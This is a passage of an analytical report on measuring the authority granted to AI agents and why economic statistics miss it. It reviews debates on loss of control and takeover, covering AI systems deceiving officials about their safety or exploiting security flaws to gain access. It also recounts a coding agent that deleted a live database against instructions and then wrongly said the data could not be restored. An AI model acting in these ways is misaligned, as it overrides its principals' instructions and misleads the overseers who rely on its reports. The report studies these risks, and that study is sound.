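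| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A comes first under the arithmetic mean (the sum of the three scores divided by three), but B comes first under the geometric mean (the cube root of their product). A's high scores fully offset its low autonomy score in the arithmetic mean but only partly in the geometric mean.

The arithmetic mean is defensible when each component matters on its own. For example, a security team might worry about someone stealing agent A's credentials. The thief would get A's access and privileges, and might not need approval from A's supervisor.

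The geometric mean makes more sense for estimating what an agent can do unsupervised, because acting unsupervised requires all three components. An agent with scores of 0, 0.9 and 0.9 can't reach anything. Its geometric mean would be 0, but its arithmetic mean would be 0.6, the same as B's.

The ranking also depends on the weights, and defensible weights can reverse it under either mean. With the arithmetic mean, B overtakes A if autonomy has more than 37.5 per cent of the total weight. With the geometric mean, A overtakes B if autonomy has less than about 18 per cent.

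A's autonomy score of 0.1 also depends on its supervisor refusing dangerous commands. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only about 14 per cent of the dangerous commands they saw. If A's supervisor were equally inattentive, A's real autonomy could be closer to 0.9, and A would rank first under both averages.

### What both averages leave out

Neither average accounts for whether anyone can undo an agent's actions. *Separating Capability from Permission* contrasts an agent that commits code, which a programmer can reverse, with one that sends commands to a chemical process. Both could score 0.6 on access, privileges and autonomy. Tomašev and colleagues suggest standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse, and permissions that adapt to the risk in areas such as healthcare.

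Adding reversibility as a fourth score would help only a little. An agent that can take 999 kinds of reversible action and one irreversible kind would have an excellent average score for reversibility. Counting the irreversible actions that agents can take without approval would be more useful.

The averages also don't show whether agents are likely to fail together. Suppose 100 agents each run on a different model, and each model has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of receiving an update that makes its agent fail. On average one agent fails per year, and a year in which all of them fail is practically impossible. If all 100 run on one model, the average is still one failure per year, but every agent fails in about one year out of 100 and none fail in the other years.

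*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) similarly warns that a few models may in effect make decisions that millions of different people used to make. In RAND's terms, one model could have a single vote on each of 1,000 committees. No committee would look as if an AI controlled it, but the model could tip close votes in all of them the same way.

Measuring how one agent's failure affects others requires data on the connections between them. Narayanan and Nagaraj represent a company's agents as a network, in which a failed safety check on one agent blocks every agent that depends on it. In their simulation of 17 agents, one failure blocked six others and left ten running. An inventory could add the underlying model to this network, so that a faulty model update would flag every agent built on that model.

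### Krueger's objection

AI researcher David Krueger raises a broader objection in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*. Krueger argues that many proposed measures of gradual disempowerment, in which humanity would lose control little by little as it hands decisions to AI, don't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If everyone used AI to write all their code, they might no longer understand their own software, or they might be making things they could never make before. Boudreaux, for example, told RAND that AI had in many ways increased their own agency by letting them build apps and simulations.

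The objection is strongest against adoption figures such as Brookings' index. It applies somewhat less to measures of authority, because they record what an agent may do without asking. But letting an agent pay small bills may give someone more control over their life, especially if they can check the payments and withdraw the permission.

Krueger suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI. Researchers could also ask whether people feel disempowered, test whether they can predict what a system will do, or send reviewers examples they should reject and see how many they approve, as Anthropic did with its planted commands. Krueger thinks counting the options open to people isn't enough, because a remote control for the universe would be of little use to someone who didn't know what the buttons did.

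The replies mostly raise complications with these remedies rather than dispute the objection. One commenter asks what "empowered" means, and whether modern society empowers the typical person. Another compares AI to musical instruments. A piano lets a composer write music that would be nearly impossible with the voice alone. Programming sound waves directly can produce any sound, but it doesn't empower people in the same way. By this standard, a tool's value depends on how well a person can direct it, which a list of permissions doesn't show.

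Another reply is that planted examples mainly test for failures that researchers expect and can easily define. An employee may spot a dangerous action and report it, but the company may respond slowly, or not at all because it fears liability. Oversight would then have failed even though the employee passed Krueger's test.

### The case for a dashboard

The OECD describes a long-running dispute between "aggregators", who want a single figure, and "non-aggregators", who would stop at a set of well-chosen indicators. Aggregators argue that one figure can capture something real and that it attracts attention from journalists and policymakers. Non-aggregators object mainly that the weights used to combine the indicators are arbitrary.

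For agents' authority, the case for keeping the indicators separate is currently stronger than the case for combining them. A dashboard of separate indicators, which the European Commission calls a scoreboard, needs no rescaling, weighting or combining. It would avoid the choice of average that reversed the ranking of A and B, and it could show a missing figure as missing.

A first version might include these indicators:

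| Indicator | Unit | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Spending possible without approval | Dollars per week | The most that agents could spend unsupervised |
| Irreversible actions allowed without approval | Agents with each permission | Powers that an average can hide |
| Planted errors that reviewers catch | Percentage | Whether human approval works |
| Agents that run on the most common model | Percentage | How many could fail together |
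| Time to withdraw access and return the work to people | Hours | Whether people could take back control |

The last row follows Moon and Boudreaux's recommendation that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making. Replacing staff who used to do the work could take months, even though revoking a token may take minutes.

With a dashboard, however, companies and politicians can quote whichever indicator suits them. A company could announce that it had lowered its agents' spending limits without mentioning that it had also given them permission to delete customer records. The publisher could make this harder by fixing the list of indicators and their definitions in advance and releasing all the figures together.

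## What economic statistics record

Governments publish regular figures on output, hours worked and businesses' use of AI. These figures may not reflect a large transfer of authority to agents, because most of them track money and a change in an agent's permissions often involves none.

### A $200 subscription in the national accounts

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services a country produces. To avoid counting anything twice, statisticians take the value of each firm's output and subtract its intermediate inputs, which are the goods and services it buys from other firms and uses up in production. The remainder is the firm's value added.

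Suppose an accounting firm sells $10,000 of bookkeeping to households each month and has no outside costs. It starts paying an American AI company $200 a month for an agent with administrator rights. The accounting firm's value added falls to $9,800 and the AI company's sales add the other $200, so total value added is still $10,000.

| What changes | Effect on monthly GDP | Effect on the agent's authority |
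|---|---|---|
| The firm subscribes and lets the agent read its records | None | Gains access |
| The firm gives the agent administrator rights | None | Rises sharply |
| The AI company raises the fee to $300 | None | None |
| Staff use the time saved to sell $1,000 more bookkeeping | Up $1,000 | None |

If the AI company were abroad, the fee would be an import and GDP would fall by $200. If a household bought the subscription, GDP would include the whole fee as consumption. No official series would record the administrator rights in either case.

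Even the fees firms pay for AI services are hard to find in economic statistics. The US national accounts have no separate line for AI (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*). According to *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025), statistical agencies do not collect data on which AI services firms buy, and existing surveys tend to combine AI services with other software.

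Labour productivity is output per hour worked. If the accounting firm's staff do the same bookkeeping in 150 hours a month instead of 160, value added per hour rises from $62.50 to about $65, even after the agent's fee. The figure doesn't show whether the agent posts entries itself or drafts them for an accountant to approve. It can also be wrong, because statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. If the firm cut its prices and the official price index missed the cut, the firm would seem to produce less.

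### The Federal Reserve staff paper

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) wrote the most recent broad review of the US evidence, a Federal Reserve staff paper titled *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. It came out on 12 November 2026, but they had completed most of the analysis in June. They found a boom in data-centre construction, rapid but mostly shallow AI adoption, and small effects on jobs and productivity.

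金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Federal Reserve paper, gives many of the paper's figures. Investment plans for new data centres exceeded $1 trillion in 2025, up from nearly $300 billion in 2024. Not all of this will be spent on schedule, because some gas turbines now take more than five years to arrive instead of two. In the paper's middle scenario, investment related to data centres reaches an annual rate of over $880 billion by the end of 2027, more than 2 per cent of GDP. About half of the spending goes on imports.

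The boom has also raised some prices. Consumer prices for a category that includes audio, video and computing equipment rose by nearly 8 per cent in the year to March 2026, after falling by about 3 per cent a year over the previous three years.

More than 40 per cent of workers used AI in their jobs by early 2026, but only about 10 per cent used it every day. About 20 per cent of firms use AI according to the Census Bureau's survey, and between 58 and 78 per cent according to other studies. Firms mostly use AI in a few functions, such as IT, marketing and finance, and use it relatively little in research and development.

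The clearest effect on jobs is among young workers. One study that Carollo and colleagues cite compared people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI with older workers in the same occupations and with workers in less exposed ones. After the launch of large language models, employment in the young group fell by 16 per cent relative to the others. Employers mainly hired fewer people rather than dismissing staff. The affected occupations make up a limited share of total employment.

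Carollo and colleagues think the recent rise in US productivity growth mostly reflects factors that predate generative AI. They also report that companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's gross output. Gross output includes sales between firms, so it would include the $200 subscription but not the agent's rights.

### Why surveys of AI use disagree

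The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers about 1.2 million businesses, each reporting once every 12 weeks. The Bureau has asked its main AI question in three forms. The percentages in the table come from Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

| Period | What the Bureau asked about | Businesses that said yes |
|---|---|---|
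| September 2023 to late 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7%, rising to about 10% |
| November 2025 to 4 October 2026 | AI in any business function | 17.3%, rising to 24.6% |
| 5 October to 1 November 2026 | "Super Intelligence", formerly called AI, in any business function | 24.2%, then 25.0% |

Most of the jump in November 2025 came from the broader question. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the last wording change followed an executive order that gave AI a new official name. The next reading was 0.4 points lower, but the series had already fallen by 1.4 points between two surveys in early 2026 with no change in wording.

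The headline figure is a share of businesses, so a shop with four employees counts as much as a company with 4,000. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, an average of 40.7 per cent used AI over the six surveys to 4 October. Brookings reports that in a 2018 Census survey, fewer than 6 per cent of firms regularly used AI, but the figure rose to 18 per cent when researchers weighted firms by number of employees.

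Surveys of workers give higher figures than surveys of businesses. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites estimates by Alex Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and colleagues that the share of American workers using generative AI in their jobs rose from 31 per cent in November 2024 to 41 per cent in November 2025. Only about 17 per cent of businesses told the Census Bureau that they used any kind of AI that month. Both figures could be right, because many people work for large firms and some use AI without telling their employers.

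Bick also found that about 13 per cent of working-age adults used generative AI every day. The share of work hours involving it rose from 4.1 per cent in late 2024 to 5.7 per cent in mid-2025. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, but that executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

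These measures of intensity could even fall as workers give AI more authority. A worker who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email every morning is a daily user, while one who spends an afternoon setting up an agent and then lets it pay suppliers unattended for a year may report hardly any hours with AI.

From November 2025 to February 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) included a longer set of AI questions, covering 15 business functions from accounting to legal work. The questions closest to delegated authority are whether AI performed tasks that employees used to do, and then whether the number of tasks was small, moderate or large. No question covers which systems the AI could reach, what it could change or who approved its actions. According to Tabarrok, 2.3 per cent of businesses said AI had increased their total employment, 2.0 per cent said it had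 reduced it and 95.7 per cent reported no change.

### Growth from building AI and growth from using it

A new data centre adds to GDP as investment, minus the value of any imported equipment, even if nobody uses the data centre. Using AI adds to GDP only if people produce more or better goods and services with it.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how much building and equipping data centres alone raised GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP. Furman assumed that 75 per cent of the excess went on imports, leaving about 0.3 per cent of GDP in domestic production. After allowing for effects such as higher interest rates, the estimated increase in GDP was still about 0.3 per cent. Adding the effect of higher share prices, which encourage people to spend more,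 brings the total to about 0.6 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the import share. If that share is about half, as Carollo and colleagues report, domestic production would be roughly 0.65 per cent of GDP before the model's other effects. However, their figure may cover different kinds of spending.

Furman's earlier and better-known estimate, which The Economist cites, was that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90 per cent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. The two estimates can't be compared directly, because the earlier one is a share of six months' growth, while the new one compares the level of GDP with the model's prediction for an economy without the boom.

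Neither estimate is evidence of delegated authority, because companies could build every planned data centre without giving any agent a new permission. They could also grant millions of permissions to agents running in existing data centres.

### Are productivity gains visible yet?

Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist and one of the best-known optimists, says "We're creating the potential to have massive productivity gains" (Wells, 2026, *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*). He also helped develop the productivity J-curve, which gives a reason to think that official figures understate early gains. Firms adopting a new technology spend heavily on training staff and redesigning their work. The national accounts treat most of this spending as a cost rather than an investment, so measured productivity dips before it rises.

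The J-curve explains how AI could be useful without yet raising measured productivity, but the figures would also be weak if AI were not very useful. To choose between these explanations, economists would need to predict when the upturn should arrive.

The economist Alex Imas argues in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the upturn has begun. Imas had previously written that gains in individual tasks were not yet showing up in the national figures, but concluded in March 2026, after a large upward revision to the data, that they now were.

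A month earlier, The Economist had estimated that productivity grew by about 1.9 per cent in 2025, slightly below its long-run average. The estimate predates the official figures, so the revision weakens it. But productivity can grow faster for reasons other than AI. Tighter immigration policy, for example, had reduced the number of workers in farming and construction, where productivity is relatively low, which alone raises the average.

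Comparing industries is a better test, because AI should help most where people can use it most. Soto and colleagues found that labour productivity was growing faster in highly exposed industries such as finance and information. However, the trends in high-, medium- and low-exposure industries had all stayed fairly steady, with no clear sign that the gap in growth rates had begun to widen.

The Economist also roughly estimated how large the effect could be. The share of work hours involving generative AI had risen by 1.6 percentage points, and studies in real workplaces found average productivity gains of 15 to 30 per cent. Multiplying the two gives about 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth in a year. This is probably too high for work that people do with AI, because it assumes they use all the time they save productively. But it leaves out the work agents do while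 nobody is working with them, which is most relevant to delegated authority.

Executives' answers about AI's effect on productivity are also mixed. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten reported no effect over the previous three years, although on average they expected a gain of 1.4 per cent over the next three. American executives surveyed by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, reported gains, but the measured gains were smaller than the ones they perceived.

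The evidence so far favours a small effect over none. Furman, writing in November, believes a small gain has begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

### Comparing authority with adoption

Several measures related to agents' authority have grown faster than the official figures. The table groups them by period as closely as the data allow. The download figures come from the AI Security Institute's count of agent tools.

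| Measure | Start | End | Increase | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly downloads of MCP servers | 80,000, January 2025 | 14 million, February 2026 | 13.9 million | 175 |
| Action tools' share of downloads | 27%, November 2024 | 65%, February 2026 | 38 points | 2.4 |
| US workers using generative AI at work | 31%, November 2024 | 41%, November 2025 | 10 points | 1.3 |
| Public software projects with traces of agents | 15.9%, end of October 2025 | 31.6%, end of May 2026 | 15.7 points | 2.0 |
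| US businesses using AI | 17.3%, mid-November 2025 | 20.6%, end of May 2026 | 3.3 points | 1.2 |

US GDP grew by 2.2 per cent in 2025, a multiple of 1.02. The multiples aren't comparable, so the first row isn't evidence that authority is growing many times faster than adoption or the economy.

Worker adoption started at 31 per cent, so it could have risen only about 3.2-fold even if every worker in the country had taken up AI. Downloads have no such ceiling, and they started from almost nothing because MCP was only about two months old in January 2025.

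In a hypothetical office of 1,000 people, 310 use AI in the first year and one has installed an agent tool. A year later, 410 use AI and 175 have installed the tool. Tool use has grown 175-fold and AI use by about a third, but the gap is much smaller when measured in new users, with 174 for the tool and 100 for AI. With real download data, the gap could be smaller still, because one person can download the same tool many times.

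The last two rows compare better because both are percentages, start at similar levels and cover almost the same months. The share of projects with traces of agents rose by nearly five times as many percentage points as the share of businesses using AI. But the project count is partly cumulative, while the Census Bureau asks only about the past two weeks. Agents are also most common in public software projects, and a trace of an agent doesn't show that it could merge its own work.

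### What a fair test would need

To show that AI agents' authority is growing faster than AI adoption, researchers would have to follow the same firms over the same period and use the same definitions throughout. They would need to record whether each firm used AI and which important actions its agents could take without approval.

Suppose researchers follow 1,000 firms for a year. The number using AI rises from 200 to 250, and the number that let an agent pay suppliers without approval rises from 20 to 75. The share of AI-using firms that grant this permission therefore rises from 10 to 30 per cent. Repeated downloads and differences between samples couldn't explain the result, so it would be good evidence that this kind of authority was growing faster than adoption. Researchers would also need the payment limits, because 75 firms that each allow $50 have granted less spending authority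 than 20 that each allow $10,000.

A comparison with GDP is harder, because a percentage increase in permissions has no obvious equivalent in dollars of output. Researchers could instead test whether authority rises before output per hour does. They could compare firms that gave agents more authority with similar firms that didn't, and check whether output per hour later rose faster in the first group. If output per hour rose in the same quarter as the permissions, authority would not have risen first.

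Differences in publication dates can distort this test. Download counts are available monthly, whereas GDP is quarterly and statisticians revise it, sometimes by enough to change an economist's mind, as happened with Imas. Permissions could therefore appear to lead output only because their figures come out sooner.

No published study meets these conditions. The existing figures are consistent with authority growing faster than adoption and output, but they don't establish it. Slow growth in the official figures also doesn't show how much risk agents pose.

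### Proposals to change the statistics

The 2025 System of National Accounts, the standard that countries use to calculate GDP, now treats AI as a distinct type of software. This will help identify investment in AI, but not firms' use of AI subscriptions.

Coyle and Poquiz want agencies to collect administrative or transaction data on the AI services that firms buy, including their type and value. Agencies could then trace AI through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. Coyle and Poquiz warn that even this would miss changes in how firms work. Input-output tables from the Industrial Revolution would have shown rising quantities of steam engines and cotton, but not the arrival of the factory. Someone would have had to count factories and their workers to detect that change.

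Brookings proposes satellite accounts (extra tables linked to the national accounts) to identify AI-related capital, services and changes in labour. *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey*, from the US think tank FAI, responds to a Census Bureau plan to drop a question on software spending from a large annual survey. It recommends keeping the question and adding one on AI spending.

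The Bureau also plans to change its two-weekly survey. According to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026), it would move questions on generative AI and its effect on total employment into the regular questionnaire, add a question about AI's effect on new employees, and repeat the longer set of AI questions.

| Proposal | What it would record about the accounting firm |
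|---|---|
| AI spending question | The $200 fee, as part of the firm's annual total |
| AI in input-output tables | Sales from the AI industry to accountants |
| Satellite accounts | AI services and capital in the industry |
| Task-based labour surveys | Time staff spend on bookkeeping with AI |
| New regular Census questions | Whether the firm uses generative AI, and whether this affected hiring |
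| Brookings' usage index | The amount of text the agent processed |

None of these statistics would record that the agent had administrator rights. Some might change indirectly, for example if the agent processed more text after getting those rights, but nobody could infer the rights from that change.

Official surveys have already measured delegated authority among people. Jarmin's *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics* lists three Census Bureau surveys with questions on AI, including one on management practices in manufacturing. In past rounds of that survey, the Bureau asked how much a factory could spend on equipment without approval from headquarters. It could similarly ask how much a firm's AI agents may spend without a person's approval, and whether they can delete records or change other users' access. The Bureau would first have to check whether respondents knew the answers,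 since nearly half of the organisations in the EMA survey couldn't easily produce a full record of what one agent had done in the past month.

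## Whether delegated authority can be dangerous before it shows up in GDP

A company can give an agent administrator rights without changing any official economic statistic. This might not matter for safety if dangerous amounts of authority always brought large gains in output, because GDP would then give some warning. Researchers disagree about whether GDP would give that warning.

### The argument in three steps

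1. The harm an AI system can do depends on what it can reach and what it may do there.
2. Some access costs almost nothing to grant but could lead to great damage.
3. The possible harm can therefore rise while output barely changes.

Suppose 1,000 private water companies each pay $200 a month for an agent and let it control their pumps. The fees come to $2.4 million a year, less than a ten-millionth of US GDP. Yet a fault in the agent could cut off water to millions of people.

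This argument is sound, but it shows only that harm is possible. Actual harm also requires a trigger, such as a fault, an attacker or a model pursuing a goal nobody gave it, and safeguards that fail to stop it. Knight Capital's loss of more than $460 million in 45 minutes shows that both can occur at one firm. The dispute is about whether harm to a whole country, or to humanity, could come before AI noticeably speeds up growth.

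### One deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. Lemkin reported that the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, after he had told it to make no more changes. The agent wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it. Replit's chief executive acknowledged the deletion and said the company was separating development databases from live ones.

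The case supports the first two steps. The agent could delete the records because it had a working connection to the live database, and Lemkin's instruction did not remove any of its privileges. Replit could have withheld that connection without any visible effect on GDP.

The case is much weaker evidence about larger dangers. It can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents had similar access and deleted nothing. It doesn't show that the agent had a goal of its own, since an ordinary error would explain the deletion. The damage was also small and reversible. Stix and colleagues would probably call it a "deviation", their term for harm too small to count as a national-level event in US government risk assessments. Their more severe categories are "bounded" loss of control, which causes great damage and is hard to contain, and "strict" loss of control, which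 ends in human extinction. They think some deviations may be early warnings of more serious events, but a list of deviations can't show how often such events would follow.

### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

The best-known argument that catastrophe could come before economic growth speeds up is in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020). It focuses on the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, which would probably be a period rather than a single day. Kokotajlo thinks this is reasonably likely to come before world output grows noticeably faster, which a later comment defines as about 9 per cent a year or more.

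The essay treats faster growth and the point of no return as separate effects of better AI. Each requires certain abilities and then takes time to happen, and Kokotajlo sees no reason to expect them together. The point of no return could come first in several ways:

- One AI that costs $1 million a day to run might be enough to guide a political faction to power, whereas automating much of the economy requires AI that is cheaper than people.
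- Faster growth requires companies to design products, build factories and compete with established firms. Conquest can be quicker, as when Cortés took Mexico in two years.
- An AI with harmful goals might only have to persuade the authorities that its safety measures had worked and that its few critics were too cautious.
- Rival governments might keep their best AI for themselves instead of letting companies sell it.
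- Causing a catastrophe may be easier than speeding up growth. Kokotajlo wrote in 2020 that dozens of actors could already do the former and none the latter.

These scenarios show that the two events could happen years apart, but they don't show which is more likely to come first. Kokotajlo calls the arguments inconclusive and accepts that growth could speed up years before the point of no return. Several of the scenarios also need little delegated authority. An AI could mislead officials through conversation alone, so GDP and a count of agents' permissions might both fail to give warning.

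Kokotajlo also argues from history that European powers controlled the oceans and ruled most of the Americas by 1700, but world growth didn't pick up much until about 1850. A critic replied that growth in the leading countries was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population grew by about 0.14 per cent a year between 1000 and 1500, then by 0.39 per cent a year until 1700. Kokotajlo conceded that the example was weaker evidence than it had seemed, but still thought Europe had passed its point of no return before an observer could have been sure that growth had changed.

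Matthew Barnett, commenting on the essay, argued that technologies such as steam engines, electric motors and computers can even reduce output at first, because they require costly reorganisation. This supports Kokotajlo's claim that growth lags behind technology, but it doesn't establish that danger appears before growth does.

Regulation could lengthen the delay before delegated authority shows up in GDP. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* discusses the possibility that governments keep AI from changing industries such as housing and medicine, so that even very strong AI makes few people richer. It suggests asking which statistics would have shown computers replacing typists. For agents, a comparable statistic would be the number of decisions that people used to approve but no longer do.

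### Christiano's expectation of earlier growth

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects more warning from economic growth. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 per cent a year, roughly six times the usual rate, which would be hard to miss.

Christiano argues that very powerful AI should exist before overwhelmingly powerful AI, probably by years rather than months, and that people will put it to work. If a system could plan a successful coup, a weaker version a year or two earlier could presumably manage factories or design products well, and companies would have strong reasons to use it. There would be no economic warning only if the last improvement were enormous or thousands of competing firms passed up the profits. Christiano also treats growth as a sign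 of other large changes, including military advantages.

Kokotajlo reports that Christiano read the essay and wasn't convinced. Christiano argued that AI products will take much less time to develop than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy one version widely before a substantially better one existed.

Their disagreement therefore depends on how fast AI spreads compared with how fast it improves. If a model takes two years to raise output noticeably and a much better one arrives every six months, companies will have models four generations ahead by the time the first one affects growth. If a model raises output noticeably within three months, it would affect growth before the next one arrives.

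Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance to a "fast takeoff", in which the predicted four-year doubling doesn't come first. A comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently also by Christiano, raised the chance to 40 to 50 per cent, though mostly for cases close to the boundary. Even on Christiano's view, slow growth is only moderately reassuring. The prediction also concerns AI that transforms the world, so it doesn't rule out an agent disabling a power grid while growth is still normal.

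### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a different reason for optimism in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change the world. Electric motors brought factories little benefit for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned their factories around production lines.

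They expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are costly. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, made by the health software company Epic. It appeared accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Hospitals learn from failures like this to test a tool carefully before they rely on it.

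In their safety argument, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They accept that capability may keep growing and want organisations to limit the power that comes with it. Organisations can do this with least privilege, audits, reversible actions and circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety limit. None of these requires a person to approve every action. Narayanan and Kapoor expect systems that need such approval to lose out to cheaper, less safe ones, or the approval to become a formality. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that such limits lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them just by improving its own design.

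They also expect organisations to demand proof of reliability before granting consequential access, so an AI that followed instructions too literally would fail at small jobs and never be given large ones. They cite driverless cars, where Waymo has been cautious and succeeded commercially, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit failed partly because of safety problems.

The evidence on agents only partly supports this. California requires companies to complete test miles before their cars can drive with no one on board. But a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, and only a third of organisations in the EMA survey gave new agents no more access than their task required. Proof seems to come before authority when a regulator requires it, but much less reliably when an employee can grant access from a settings menu.

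Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their argument, and they accept that one company's agent could cause a catastrophe if it controlled nearly every consumer device. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they separate their economic argument from their argument about misuse. Slow adoption by companies delays effects on jobs, but attackers can use AI before companies adopt it. Defence depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the economy, slow GDP growth is not evidence of safety from attackers.

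A critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. The objection is fair, because gradual growth alone can't show what AI will eventually be able to do. But it doesn't refute the claim that organisations can limit an AI's access.

### Different meanings of "integrated"

These writers can look at the same company and disagree about whether AI has become part of it.

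| Writer | When AI is integrated | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | It does enough productive work to speed up growth | Output |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | People and organisations have changed how they work around it | Hours of use and the tasks involved |
| Kokotajlo | It can influence whether people are still able to change course | Political and military influence, which is hard to count |
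| Stix and colleagues | It has broad access and permissions in a high-stakes setting | An inventory of those grants |

Suppose a bank gives an agent administrator rights. By Stix and colleagues' definition, the agent is integrated immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor would not call it integrated until staff had reorganised their work around it, which might take years. Christiano's measure would not change until many such firms had increased their output.

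The *Guide* says that "deployment is not diffusion", because access to a product matters less than how much people use it. Almost a year after "thinking" models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose one on a given day. Usage is the right measure for predicting economic effects, but not for measuring authority, because an agent keeps its authority on days when nobody uses it.

### How authority could build up

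Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability" that begins when a sufficiently capable AI system has, or could get, enough access and permissions to cause loss of control. People might create this state by misjudging a system, accepting more risk to make it more useful, or trying to keep up with competitors. The AI might also create it by exploiting security flaws to gain access nobody intended it to have. This state need not cause harm at first, but a malfunction or a harmful goal could then cause a disaster.

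Stix and colleagues argue that most paths from this state eventually lead to loss of control, because nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction. This follows if the yearly risk stays constant. A risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to about 63 per cent over a century. But if better safeguards halved the risk every year, starting from 1 per cent, the total would stay below 2 per cent however long the state lasted. Stix and colleagues give no probabilities, so they have shown that the state is hazardous but not that disaster is nearly certain. They themselves recommend monitoring and emergency plans to prevent disaster.

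*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI system malfunctions. Governments have had to consider their citizens' interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and serve in armies. Businesses depend on workers and customers, and ideas spread only if people pass them on. If AI takes over these roles, the institutions may have less reason to serve people. Each replacement could be sensible by itself, and anyone who refused to use AI might fall behind those who used it.

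GDP could then be misleading in the opposite direction, rising while people lost influence. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first and collapse before automation is complete. Output and wages would look good during the years when people still had the most power to change course.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People protest, form movements and change laws, often in response to what they expect rather than what has happened. Jedlička thinks the conflict over AI could itself be among the most serious disruptions, and doesn't conclude that the future is safe. California's decision to revoke Cruise's permit shows that institutions can take authority back. But that decision followed a visible injury, and a slow loss of influence may not include a comparable event.

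Existing indicators can test some of the premises:

| Premise | Whose | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| People grant agents broader permissions over time | Stix and colleagues | Supported in programming, thin elsewhere |
| Agents gain access to high-stakes systems | Stix and colleagues | Good records for driverless cars, few for other equipment |
| Competition makes organisations loosen controls | Stix and colleagues | Plausible, but no indicator records why a firm removed an approval |
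| A severe malfunction will eventually happen | Stix and colleagues | Small incidents can't settle it |
| Institutions come to need people less | Kulveit and colleagues | Some weaker hiring of young workers, little on taxes or armies |
| People can't win back lost influence | Kulveit and colleagues | No direct test yet, though RAND's proposed trends in overrides would help |

Economic statistics are more useful for testing Kulveit and colleagues' account than for detecting the state of vulnerability. A fall in workers' share of income, for example, would support the claim that the economy depends less on people, but it would not show which agents can shut down a power station.

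### What the answer depends on

Broad and concentrated access have different economic effects. A million agents that each handle one person's invoices might raise output measurably, while ten agents that control a national payment system might not. Stix and colleagues suggest treating critical infrastructure, the armed forces and AI research as high-stakes settings. In AI research, for example, a few companies could give agents great influence over future models while the rest of the economy carried on as before.

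Extensive permissions are less dangerous if people can withdraw them quickly. But a company can revoke a login in a minute and still be too late to stop a deletion that takes a second. It may also hesitate to revoke access if it no longer has the staff to take over the work, or if it fears losing customers to a rival whose agents keep running. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is weakest for actions that people can't reverse, such as publishing stolen medical records.

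When agents share a model's faults, an accident can be larger and harder to catch. The Center on Long-Term Risk version of Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* lists variety among AI systems as one of the conditions that matter more than growth. An AI reviewer built on the same model as the agent it checks may overlook a fault they share. Using different models would reduce this risk, unless they had learned the same mistake from similar training data. Data on which models companies use could show how much variety there is, but only tests could show whether the models fail in the same situations.

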